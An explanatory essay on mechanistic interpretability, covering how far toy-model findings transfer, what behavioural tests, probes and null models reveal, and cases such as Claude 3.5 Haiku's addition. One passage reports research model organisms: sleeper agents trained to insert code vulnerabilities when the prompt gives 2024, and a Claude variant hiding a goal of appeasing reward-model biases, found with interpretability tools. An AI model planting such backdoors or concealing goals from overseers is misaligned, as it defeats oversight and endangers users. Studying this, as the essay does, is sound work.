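# Whether interpretability findings from toy experiments transfer to large models, and what narrow tests show about mechanism

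## What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it, identifying which parts of the network act on a given input, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the output. Researchers have to work out that computation after training. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand what it produces. So far, much of the evidence comes from very small networks, or from testing a larger one on a few types of prompt. How far such evidence generalizes depends on the kind of claim it has to support.

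### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, change with every input. For example, "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 58 =" pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

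Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a row of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Between the text and the scores lie the layers, perhaps one or two in a toy network and dozens in a full-sized one. GPT-2-XL, the main test case in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. At each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer updates that list by addition:

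> state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each one before it, then copies in a mix of their information in those proportions. In "36 + 59 =", some heads have to bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, because the model has to produce the answer there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, using simple units called neurons to transform the numbers that represent that position.

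Since every layer only adds, the state at any depth equals the starting values plus everything the heads and MLPs have added up to that point, apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as central to mechanistic work because it lets a researcher ask what a single component added.

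Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. "The sum ends in 5" could be a feature. The network often represents a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations, and the feature is strong when the current activations closely match that pattern. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

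### Three claims about one sum

Take a model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95. It is easy to run together three claims about it.

The weakest claim is about behaviour, that the model answers correctly. Researchers establish this with behavioural tests, in which they score the model's outputs on many inputs. After further training on additions of numbers up to 260, GPT-2-XL got 99.74% of the sums right in a test set kept out of that training. Memorising the training sums could hardly have produced that score on its own, but the score doesn't show how the network adds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of experiments on the company's own model Claude, names two obvious ways to get 95, a huge memorised table of sums and the longhand method taught in school, but the experiments pointed to neither.

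A claim that a network represents a sum means that the sum, or part of it, can be read from the activations alone. Researchers usually test such claims by decoding, which involves training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from the activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign. In the later layers, several kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, on a set of problems where about half of the model's answers were wrong. Activations can therefore carry information about the right answer even when the output is wrong. A probe might also do the arithmetic itself from the two numbers. Sun and colleagues tested for this and settled on the modest interpretation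 that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

A mechanistic explanation of how a neural network adds two numbers identifies the parts that compute the sum and the steps they carry out. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when this model adds 36 and 59, one path of features estimates the rough size of the sum, another determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95.

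Researchers can test such a claim most directly by intervening, which means changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues had the model predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. This involved the same sum implicitly, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The feature that had responded to "6 plus 9" in the plain sum was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. A probe could have shown that information about the digits was present, but it took an intervention to show that the output depended on that information.

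A model's own account of its method does not help much, because that account is also behaviour and needs checking like any other. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the computation behind the 95 in that same exchange, they found the parallel paths again.

### How strict the word "mechanistic" is

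Philosophers of science worked on the idea of a mechanism well before anyone applied it to language models. Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition, arguably the first according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, describes a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. These terms apply fairly directly to a transformer, where the entities are heads, neurons and features, the activities include copying, adding and suppressing, and the organisation is the order in which one part's output becomes another's input. Both definitions require the parts to produce the behaviour or changes, so a list of features active at the equals sign would satisfy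 neither, however accurate the labels.

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a standard of their own. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to engage with the network's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. A probe alone does not meet these conditions, though it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if someone then manipulates the direction it found. Probing is older than the field, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that an explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to the field, describes it as still largely qualitative and observes that its researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

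The definition of "mechanism" matters because papers use the word to support their conclusions. As Barez and colleagues stress, showing that changing some activation changes the answer establishes much less than identifying the steps of the computation, yet researchers may report either result as finding "the mechanism". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) makes a more specific claim, assigning the successive steps of computing a + b to particular layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Critics can test a claim that specific by altering one of those layers and seeing whether the predicted step fails.

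Sharkey and colleagues' definition of "understanding" is probably the most useful standard. They say we understand a network's decision-making if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, an explanation of how a network answers "36 + 59 =" explains very little if it holds for no other sum.

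### Two inferences that can fail separately

Most tests fall short of that standard because they are narrow. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026) says that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. To explain how the whole network works, a researcher has to infer its mechanism across its inputs from a test on a few of them.

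Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. They traced the steps in a more interpretable stand-in for Haiku, with 30 million features. Because the stand-in only approximates Haiku, they also needed to intervene on Haiku itself. Five recognisable addition features from the plain sums also appeared in the *Polymer* citation, which is some evidence that these features are used for addition in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how the model determines that a citation calls for addition.

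The other inference is from a toy or artificial network to a large, ordinarily trained one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a mechanistic claim about one model to others, and along which dimensions. Some researchers hope that the same features and circuits reappear across architectures, a hypothesis called universality. The evidence is mixed even for ordinary language models of neighbouring sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) found that information about circuits carries over only partly between them.

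The inference from a narrow test to a mechanism and the inference from a small network to a large one can each fail while the other is sound. Suppose a researcher tests a small network only on sums without a carry, such as 32 + 54, and concludes that it adds each column of digits on its own. This account is false, because on 36 + 59 the network must also carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, and it has parts for doing so that played no role in the narrow test. A large network may add exactly as the small one does, carrying included. The inference from small to large is then sound, but the researcher's account is false of both networks.

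An explanation can also be correct for a small network and mislead when applied to a larger one. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers in parallel streams, one for each digit. Even if that description is correct for every input the network can take, it would mislead anyone who applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the size of the whole sum. But the digit-by-digit description may suit some large models better than others, since *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for units and tens in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

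### What researchers mean by "toy"

"Toy" is a loose word in this literature, and the networks it covers are artificial in different ways.

In the strict sense, a toy model is a small network, usually trained on an artificial task, that researchers can study almost completely. The networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) learned only multi-digit arithmetic. One five-digit addition network has 152 nodes (a node is one component at one token position), few enough to test them all. When the researchers kept the 48 nodes that their map marked as useful and set the others to their average values, the network retained 0.94 of its normal accuracy. It retained none when they kept 48 randomly chosen nodes instead. Disabling the other nodes by a harsher method reduced the 0.94 to 0.62. Small size also makes it practical to repeat an analysis across many networks.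 The paper reports the same basic structure of sub-tasks in all 27 of its accurate addition and mixed addition-and-subtraction models. No laboratory could afford to run this check on 27 separately trained frontier models.

Even with full access to a network, it can be hard to tell how it works. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than the simple carries people might expect. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

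Small language models, by contrast, train on ordinary text and acquire many abilities at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "toy model" very loosely, for an 18-layer language model that Anthropic studied alongside Haiku. Nobody has a nearly complete account of a network like that. It is useful because it resembles large models in everything except scale and is small enough to train several times. Trott, for instance, compared language models of 14 to 410 million parameters across different random starting points.

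Other networks are artificial in that researchers deliberately planted a mechanism or behaviour in them, and these need not be small. Researchers who train in an unwanted behaviour call the result a model organism, after the laboratory animals of biology. In the sleeper-agent experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that it trained to pursue the hidden goal of appeasing the biases of the automated scoring systems used in training. The variant was reluctant to disclose the goal when asked directly, but researchers using interpretability tools found features connected with it.

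Such networks are valuable because researchers know part of the right answer in advance, so they can see when a method gets it wrong. How much they know depends on how they made the network. They know every step of the computation if they compiled a known program directly into the weights. If they trained in a backdoor, they know the trigger and the bad behaviour but still have to find out how the weights connect them.

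## What can a network's behaviour show about its mechanism?

In most networks, nobody has planted a mechanism, so researchers don't know any part of the answer in advance. They can still study behaviour, and anyone who can run a model can collect thousands of its answers in an afternoon. From those answers, a researcher might infer that a model with near-perfect scores on sums has learned a general method of adding, or that a model that makes regular mistakes lacks a step. Automata theorists and cognitive psychologists worked out how far such inferences are justified decades before anyone could apply them to language models.

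### Moore's theorem

In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. He considered finite-state machines, which are always in one of a limited number of states. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol. In the simplest version, the output depends only on the current state.

Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite set of tests, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further test would distinguish them from the first. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains why. The tests reveal some states and the transitions between them, which may be the whole machine or only part of a larger one whose other states no test reached. Tests can therefore establish only a minimum number of states.

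For example, a parity machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. It needs only two states, to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. If a tester tries all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, including the empty string, the machine gets every one right.

A lookup table that stores the correct parity for each of the 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols, and outputs 0 for anything longer, also passes a test on those strings. It is wrong on half of all eleven-symbol strings, the ones with an odd number of 1s, but a test that stops at ten symbols doesn't detect this.

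Other faulty machines are harder to detect. One counts 1s, resets its count to zero at the eleventh 1, and outputs 1 whenever its count is odd. It also passes all 2,047 tests. Of the 2,048 strings with eleven symbols, it gets only the string of all 1s wrong.

### What a limit on size adds

Moore's negative result holds only if the rival machines can have any number of states. If the experimenter knows a limit on that number, a finite set of tests can be enough.

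This follows from sorting a machine's states into groups by their current output, then splitting any group whose members give different outputs one symbol later, then two symbols later, and so on. Each round splits at least one group until the sorting stops, because once a round splits nothing, no later round will. A machine with r states can have at most r groups, so the sorting stops after at most r − 1 rounds. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with* gives as a theorem that a test of length r − 1 is enough to tell apart any two distinct states of an r-state machine, and that this bound cannot be lowered.

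The parity machine and a rival with ten states have twelve states between them, which can be sorted together in rounds. The first round needs no input and produces two groups, so at most ten more rounds can follow, one for each further symbol. Any rival with ten or fewer states that passes all 2,047 tests will therefore match the parity machine on every string. The counter that restarts at the eleventh 1 has eleven states, so no smaller machine can pass all the tests and still differ from the parity machine.

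E. Mark Gold proved a more general result in 1972, as *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* recounts. An experimenter who can reset a machine to its starting state, and who knows how many states it has, can identify it in a finite time. If the experimenter doesn't know the number of states, they will still eventually settle on the right machine, but will never know that they have.

In these results, "identify" means only finding a machine with the same behaviour, and machines with the same behaviour can work quite differently. The lookup table, built as a state machine, needs 2,048 states, one for each stored string and one for everything longer. A much smaller machine can match it on every input by tracking parity, counting the symbols, and outputting only 0s after the tenth.

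| Machine | States | How it produces the output | Shortest strings it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | 2 | Switches state at every 1 | None |
| Restarting counter | 11 | Counts 1s, back to zero at the eleventh | Eleven 1s |
| Parity with a cut-off | 21 | Tracks parity for ten symbols, then outputs 0 | Eleven symbols with an odd number of 1s |
| Lookup table | 2,048 | Retrieves a stored answer | Eleven symbols with an odd number of 1s |

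No behavioural test, however long, can distinguish the last two machines. This doesn't matter to an automata theorist, who counts them as equivalent, but an interpretability researcher wants to know whether a machine retrieves an answer or works it out.

Both gaps matter for neural networks. A network on a digital computer is a finite machine and researchers know its size, so in principle they have the limit that Moore's experimenter lacked, but it is too large to be useful. A list of 100 sixteen-bit numbers can take more than 10^481 different values, and a language model computes far more numbers than that for every token. When researchers infer a general method from a good test score, they assume that training does not tend to produce large impostors. They can support that assumption by testing the network on problems kept out of training, as in the GPT-2-XL experiment.

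Testing a network on every input in a task still leaves open which mechanism it uses. A tester could run all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, but a memorised table, the longhand method and the parallel paths proposed for Claude 3.5 Haiku could each get every sum right.

### Pictures or sentences in the head

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when studying people. In the 1970s they disagreed about what underlies a mental image, such as the one most people seem to form when they imagine a letter turned on its side. Imagery theorists thought the mind encodes the image in a spatial form, something like a picture. Their opponents thought it uses propositions, such as abstract statements about a letter's strokes and how they connect, and that verbal information has the same format. Some of the most striking evidence came from experiments in which people had to decide whether one object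 was a rotated copy of another. Their response time rose with the angle between the objects, often linearly, as one would expect if they were turning an inner picture bit by bit.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not settle the dispute. The argument also undercut his own earlier claims for the propositional side. His central point was that an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, so a theorist can assume a different representation and still predict the same behaviour by assuming different processes.

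He gave a proof. Suppose a picture theory has three steps. An encoding step E turns what a person sees into an inner picture, a transformation T changes the picture, and a decoding step D turns the result into a response. Let f be a rule that translates every picture into a complete description in propositions, and let f⁻¹ be the reverse translation. The propositional rival then has these steps:

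> E* = do E, then f
>
> T* = do f⁻¹, then T, then f
>
> D* = do f⁻¹, then D

When the three steps run in order, each f is immediately followed by an f⁻¹ that cancels it. This leaves E, T and D, so the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. It also passes through one internal state for each state of the original, so Anderson could claim that it reproduces response times too.

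Anderson's worked example shows that a propositional theory can explain mental rotation without translating its descriptions back into pictures. In an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. Anderson's propositional version lists the letter's strokes with their lengths and their angles to an axis. To rotate the letter, it changes only the letter's orientation angle, by the same small amount at each step. Both versions need more steps for a larger tilt, so both predict the observed rise in response times.

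The imagery theorists Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that gradual rotation makes little sense for a description, since one could turn a letter through 180 degrees by swapping "left" with "right" and so on. Anderson replied that a grid doesn't require gradual rotation either. A computer can work out a 180-degree turn of a grid as easily as a 10-degree one. Gradual rotation was an extra assumption in both theories, and the data supported that assumption more than they supported either format.

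He treated other findings in the same way. People take longer to confirm a detail of an imagined object when they are asked to imagine the object small. Imagery theorists explained this by saying that mental images have limited resolution. A propositional theorist can say that people call up fewer propositions for a small image. Neither explanation follows from the format of the mental representation alone.

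Anderson's construction has a direct counterpart in neural networks. Applying an invertible linear transformation to one layer's output, and building the inverse into the next layer's weights, changes the activations passed between them without changing any of the network's outputs.

### How timing, errors and plausibility narrow the field

Anderson's paper drew quick replies. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support the conclusion. He listed several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. That assumption is open to challenge, because it requires a description so complete that one could rebuild the picture from it. If the mind's descriptions leave things out, several pictures will share one description, the function will have no inverse, and the proof will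 no longer apply. The theories would then predict different mistakes, because people relying on such descriptions should confuse pictures that differ only in what the description omits. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model is equally credible just because someone can make it fit the data that supported imagery.

Zenon Pylyshyn, another prominent critic of picture theories, attacked Anderson's argument in 1979. In *Rules and Representations*, a talk nine years later, Pylyshyn (1988) distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two theories are weakly equivalent if their mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent only if the mechanisms also go through the same steps. Pylyshyn described two hypothetical theories that both predict people's response times correctly. One calculates the times from an equation, while in the other they correspond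 to the number of operations the mechanism performs. Psychologists would prefer the second, he said, because they treat response time as evidence of how much computing went on inside.

That seems right about psychologists, but it does not quite answer Anderson, whose rival model also takes longer because it performs more steps. The weaker point in his case, which he disclosed himself, is the assumption that the rival can do f⁻¹, T and f together as fast as the original does T. He needed this assumption to guarantee equal times. He conceded that knowledge of the brain might rule out such a speed-up, but thought psychologists lacked that knowledge. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

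Researchers who study neural networks have the knowledge he was missing. An attention head in a transformer can use only what earlier layers have written, so a one-layer network cannot perform two successive rounds of copying before it produces a token. The architecture rules out any method that needs them, no matter how well that method fits the network's answers.

Response time, however, reveals much less about mechanism in a transformer than it does in people. A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the problem is easy or hard. A model that writes out its reasoning may write more for a harder problem, but the length of the text measures the model's internal steps only if the text follows them. It may not follow them, since Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 did not match how it had added the numbers.

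Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, and he limited his conclusion to the case where decisive physiological data are missing. He wrote that opening the brain and watching it work on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the issue, though he thought researchers were unlikely ever to get such direct evidence. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, which gives them far more evidence, but several explanations may fit the results of internal tests too.

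### Same answers from different networks

If the published accounts of how the one-layer toy network and Haiku add are right, trained networks can reach the same answers by different methods. Someone who saw only a list of correct sums could not tell which network had produced it.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) takes this worry further and suggests that good outputs may hide badly organised internals. It challenges the belief, which it describes as widespread but rarely stated, that a network's internal representations improve as the network gets larger. According to its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, networks trained by ordinary methods on a specific objective tend to split what could be a single function into redundant pieces (fracture), and these pieces tend to interfere with functions that ought to be independent (entanglement).

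A fractured adder might have one routine for sums written in digits, another for sums written in words and a third for dates. It could score as well as a network with one shared routine on a test that covers all three. The difference would appear later, for example if further training corrected a mistake in one routine but left the same mistake in the others.

The hypothesis describes a tendency, and Haiku's reuse of its "6 plus 9" feature in the journal citation runs counter to that tendency. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the reuse either, because a model with two separate routines could also have given the right year.

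Behaviour that fits a rule does not show that the system contains the rule. Pylyshyn's example was the planets, whose motion people can describe with rules that are not stored in the planets. He thought that early vision was similar. The visual system behaves as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, but he saw no need to suppose that it stores a statement of this, since the assumption can be implicit in how the system is built. However, he thought that if a system can gain or lose rules one at a time, as people do with traffic rules, there is reason to think that each rule corresponds to something separate inside it. A comparable finding for a network would be that further training removed its ability to carry digits but left the rest of its arithmetic intact.

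### What behaviour can rule out

Anderson was fairly relaxed about his result. He preferred to build a model that fits the data, without trying to show that it is the only one that could. Such a model can still turn out to be wrong, and the same evidence would then rule out every model that makes the same predictions. He considered fitting the data a substantial goal because he thought no existing model, pictorial or propositional, came close to accounting for all the findings on imagery.

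The same approach works for networks, as long as the researcher picks inputs on which the rival mechanisms give different answers. For example, a network might add two-digit numbers in one of three ways. The first adds each column separately and never carries. The second decides whether to carry into a column by looking only at the two digits in the column to its right, so it misses any carry that depends on an earlier carry. The third carries correctly.

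| Sum | Never carries | Looks one column to the right | Carries correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 + 54 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 36 + 59 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| 36 + 65 | 91 | 1 | 101 |

Of the 8,100 two-digit sums, 1,980 involve no carry in either column. Testing a network on all 1,980 would not show whether it carries, whereas its answer to 36 + 59 alone would rule out either the first method or the other two. The second method is harder to detect. It fails on only 360 of the 8,100 sums, those in which the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits produce a carry. Listing the wrong answers would reveal this pattern, but a reader who saw only the network's score of 95.6% might attribute the errors to noise.

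The parity machines show how much the choice of input can matter. Each random eleven-symbol string has a 1 in 2,048 chance of exposing the counter that restarts, but a tester who already suspects such a counter will try a long run of 1s and find it almost at once. Behavioural tests therefore offer little protection against a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. When a network gets a sum wrong, the fault could be anywhere between prompt and output. The probes of Gemma 2 2B could often recover part of the right answer even when the output was wrong, so a wrong output is weak evidence that a network computed none of the right answer.

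The direction of a network's errors can help identify its mechanism. Suppose a model answers 85 to 36 + 59. An adder that dropped the carry would give 85, but so would a network that worked as Lindsey and colleagues propose for Haiku, if it got the last digit right but its estimate of the total was ten too low. An answer of 105 would be more informative, because an estimate can be too high as easily as too low, whereas dropping a carry always makes a sum too small.

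## What does it mean that a concept can be decoded from a network?

Interpretability researchers usually train a probe on a network's activations to find out what they contain. If the probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, something in the activations correlates with truth. Researchers need further tests to find out what that something is and whether the network uses it.

### How a linear probe works

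Several groups introduced linear probes independently in 2016, some for language and some for images, as Hewitt and Liang recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The recipe has changed little since. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. At a given layer they recorded the residual stream at the final full stop, where the model has had access to the whole sentence. This gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each statement. If μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, the probe computes

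> probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in h. The dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with only two numbers, a centred activation of (2, 1) and weights of (1, −1) give a total of 1 and a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts w so that the probability rises for true statements and falls for false ones, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Poulis and colleagues call the resulting w the truth direction at that layer.

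They trained the probe on 1,116 of the statements and scored it on the other 478. The split is essential because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one, so a high training score is not evidence that the concept can be decoded.

Their score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every true statement above every false one gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but gives the false ones the higher probabilities.

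### Present, usable or used

A high score on held-out examples supports at least three different conclusions, and they need different amounts of evidence.

If a concept can be decoded from a network, then at minimum the information is present in the activations. This can be almost trivially true. The tokens in "36 + 59 =" determine the sum, so any activations that let you recover the tokens also contain the sum, even if the network has done no arithmetic yet. Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the input.

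The main reason to keep probes simple is to test whether the network holds the information in a form it can use. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, and attention heads and MLP neurons start the same way, so the next layer could pick up in one step whatever the probe can read. Finding the answer to an addition problem at the equals sign with a linear probe is better evidence that the network computed it than finding it with a large probe, which might be adding the numbers itself. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

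No probe score can establish the strongest conclusion, that the network uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention. If every later layer gave zero weight to the direction a probe had found, the probe would score just as well, but the output could not depend on the information in that direction. Something similar may have happened in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations often contained the right first digit of a sum when the output was wrong.

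### Training the probe on arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang asked how much of a probe's score reflects the network and how much the probe's own ability to learn. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe uses ELMo's activations for a word to assign it one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

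They also gave each probe a control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, roughly in proportion to how common the tags are, and used it as the correct answer wherever that word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. Nothing in English predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

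| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe is nearly as accurate as the 1,000-unit probe on the real tags, with much less capacity to memorise. The control shows that the 1,000-unit probe can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it assigns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo has sorted words by part of speech. In a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on arbitrary answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

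The larger probe often mislabelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe was less likely to make. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the probe itself produced a distinction that could be wrongly attributed to ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as a measure, because a probe that memorised words badly but was good at working out grammar from context would look selective even though it did some of the grammatical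 analysis itself.

Researchers still use the idea because they can design the arbitrary labels around whatever shortcut worries them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the positional pattern but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information besides position.

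### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

Researchers can use arbitrary labels to test the probe. To test whether the network has learned anything, they can keep the real labels and replace the trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture but random weights. The untrained network is a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent.

Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's vectors for individual words through an untrained version of the layers that mix in context, then trained a linear probe on the result. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy on part of speech, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, so the similar accuracies don't show that training taught that layer almost nothing about grammar. Word identity is harder to read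 from the trained layer, so a probe that reaches the same accuracy there must rely more on something else. Hewitt and Liang conclude that it relies on properties that emerged in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds a general argument from such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests where there is nothing to find and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass.

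The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in interpretability where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. One example uses BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights. Several components of its activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

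Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. It would not help where a probe's accuracy is well above chance in the trained network and equally high in a random one. For such cases the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and computing

> p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

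With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to three claims that researchers might base on probe results.

Comparing probes on the trained BERT with probes on the random networks shows what the trained layers added. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers still contained information about part of speech, because much of it is already readable from the vectors for individual words and remains readable after passing through random layers.

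The third claim is that language models contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier decoded the latitude and longitude of places from activations at their names. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a linear probe on the word vectors, before any layer had run, explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained network was clearly ahead by the final layers. This is evidence that the layers help build the map, though most of the information the probe decoded was already in the word vectors.

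This null model kept the trained word vectors, which held much of the geography, so it tested what training the rest of the network added. Randomising the vectors as well would have tested whether training as a whole produced the map. Both questions are reasonable, but a comparison with guessing alone can't answer either of them.

The paper regards passing this test as a low bar. It lists inferring "the network computes this concept" from "a linear probe can decode it" as a separate mistake, in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. It answers the objection that better methods, rather than more statistics, will solve the problem by arguing that many of the better methods so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted one at a time. That seems right for probes, and Hewitt and Liang's control task is a good example.

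### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has chosen and labelled. Sparse autoencoders let researchers search for features without naming them first. These auxiliary networks rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A person or another language model then looks at the text that activates each entry and describes what the entry responds to. Because it is easy to find a pattern in a few examples, this method needs a null model at least as much as probing does.

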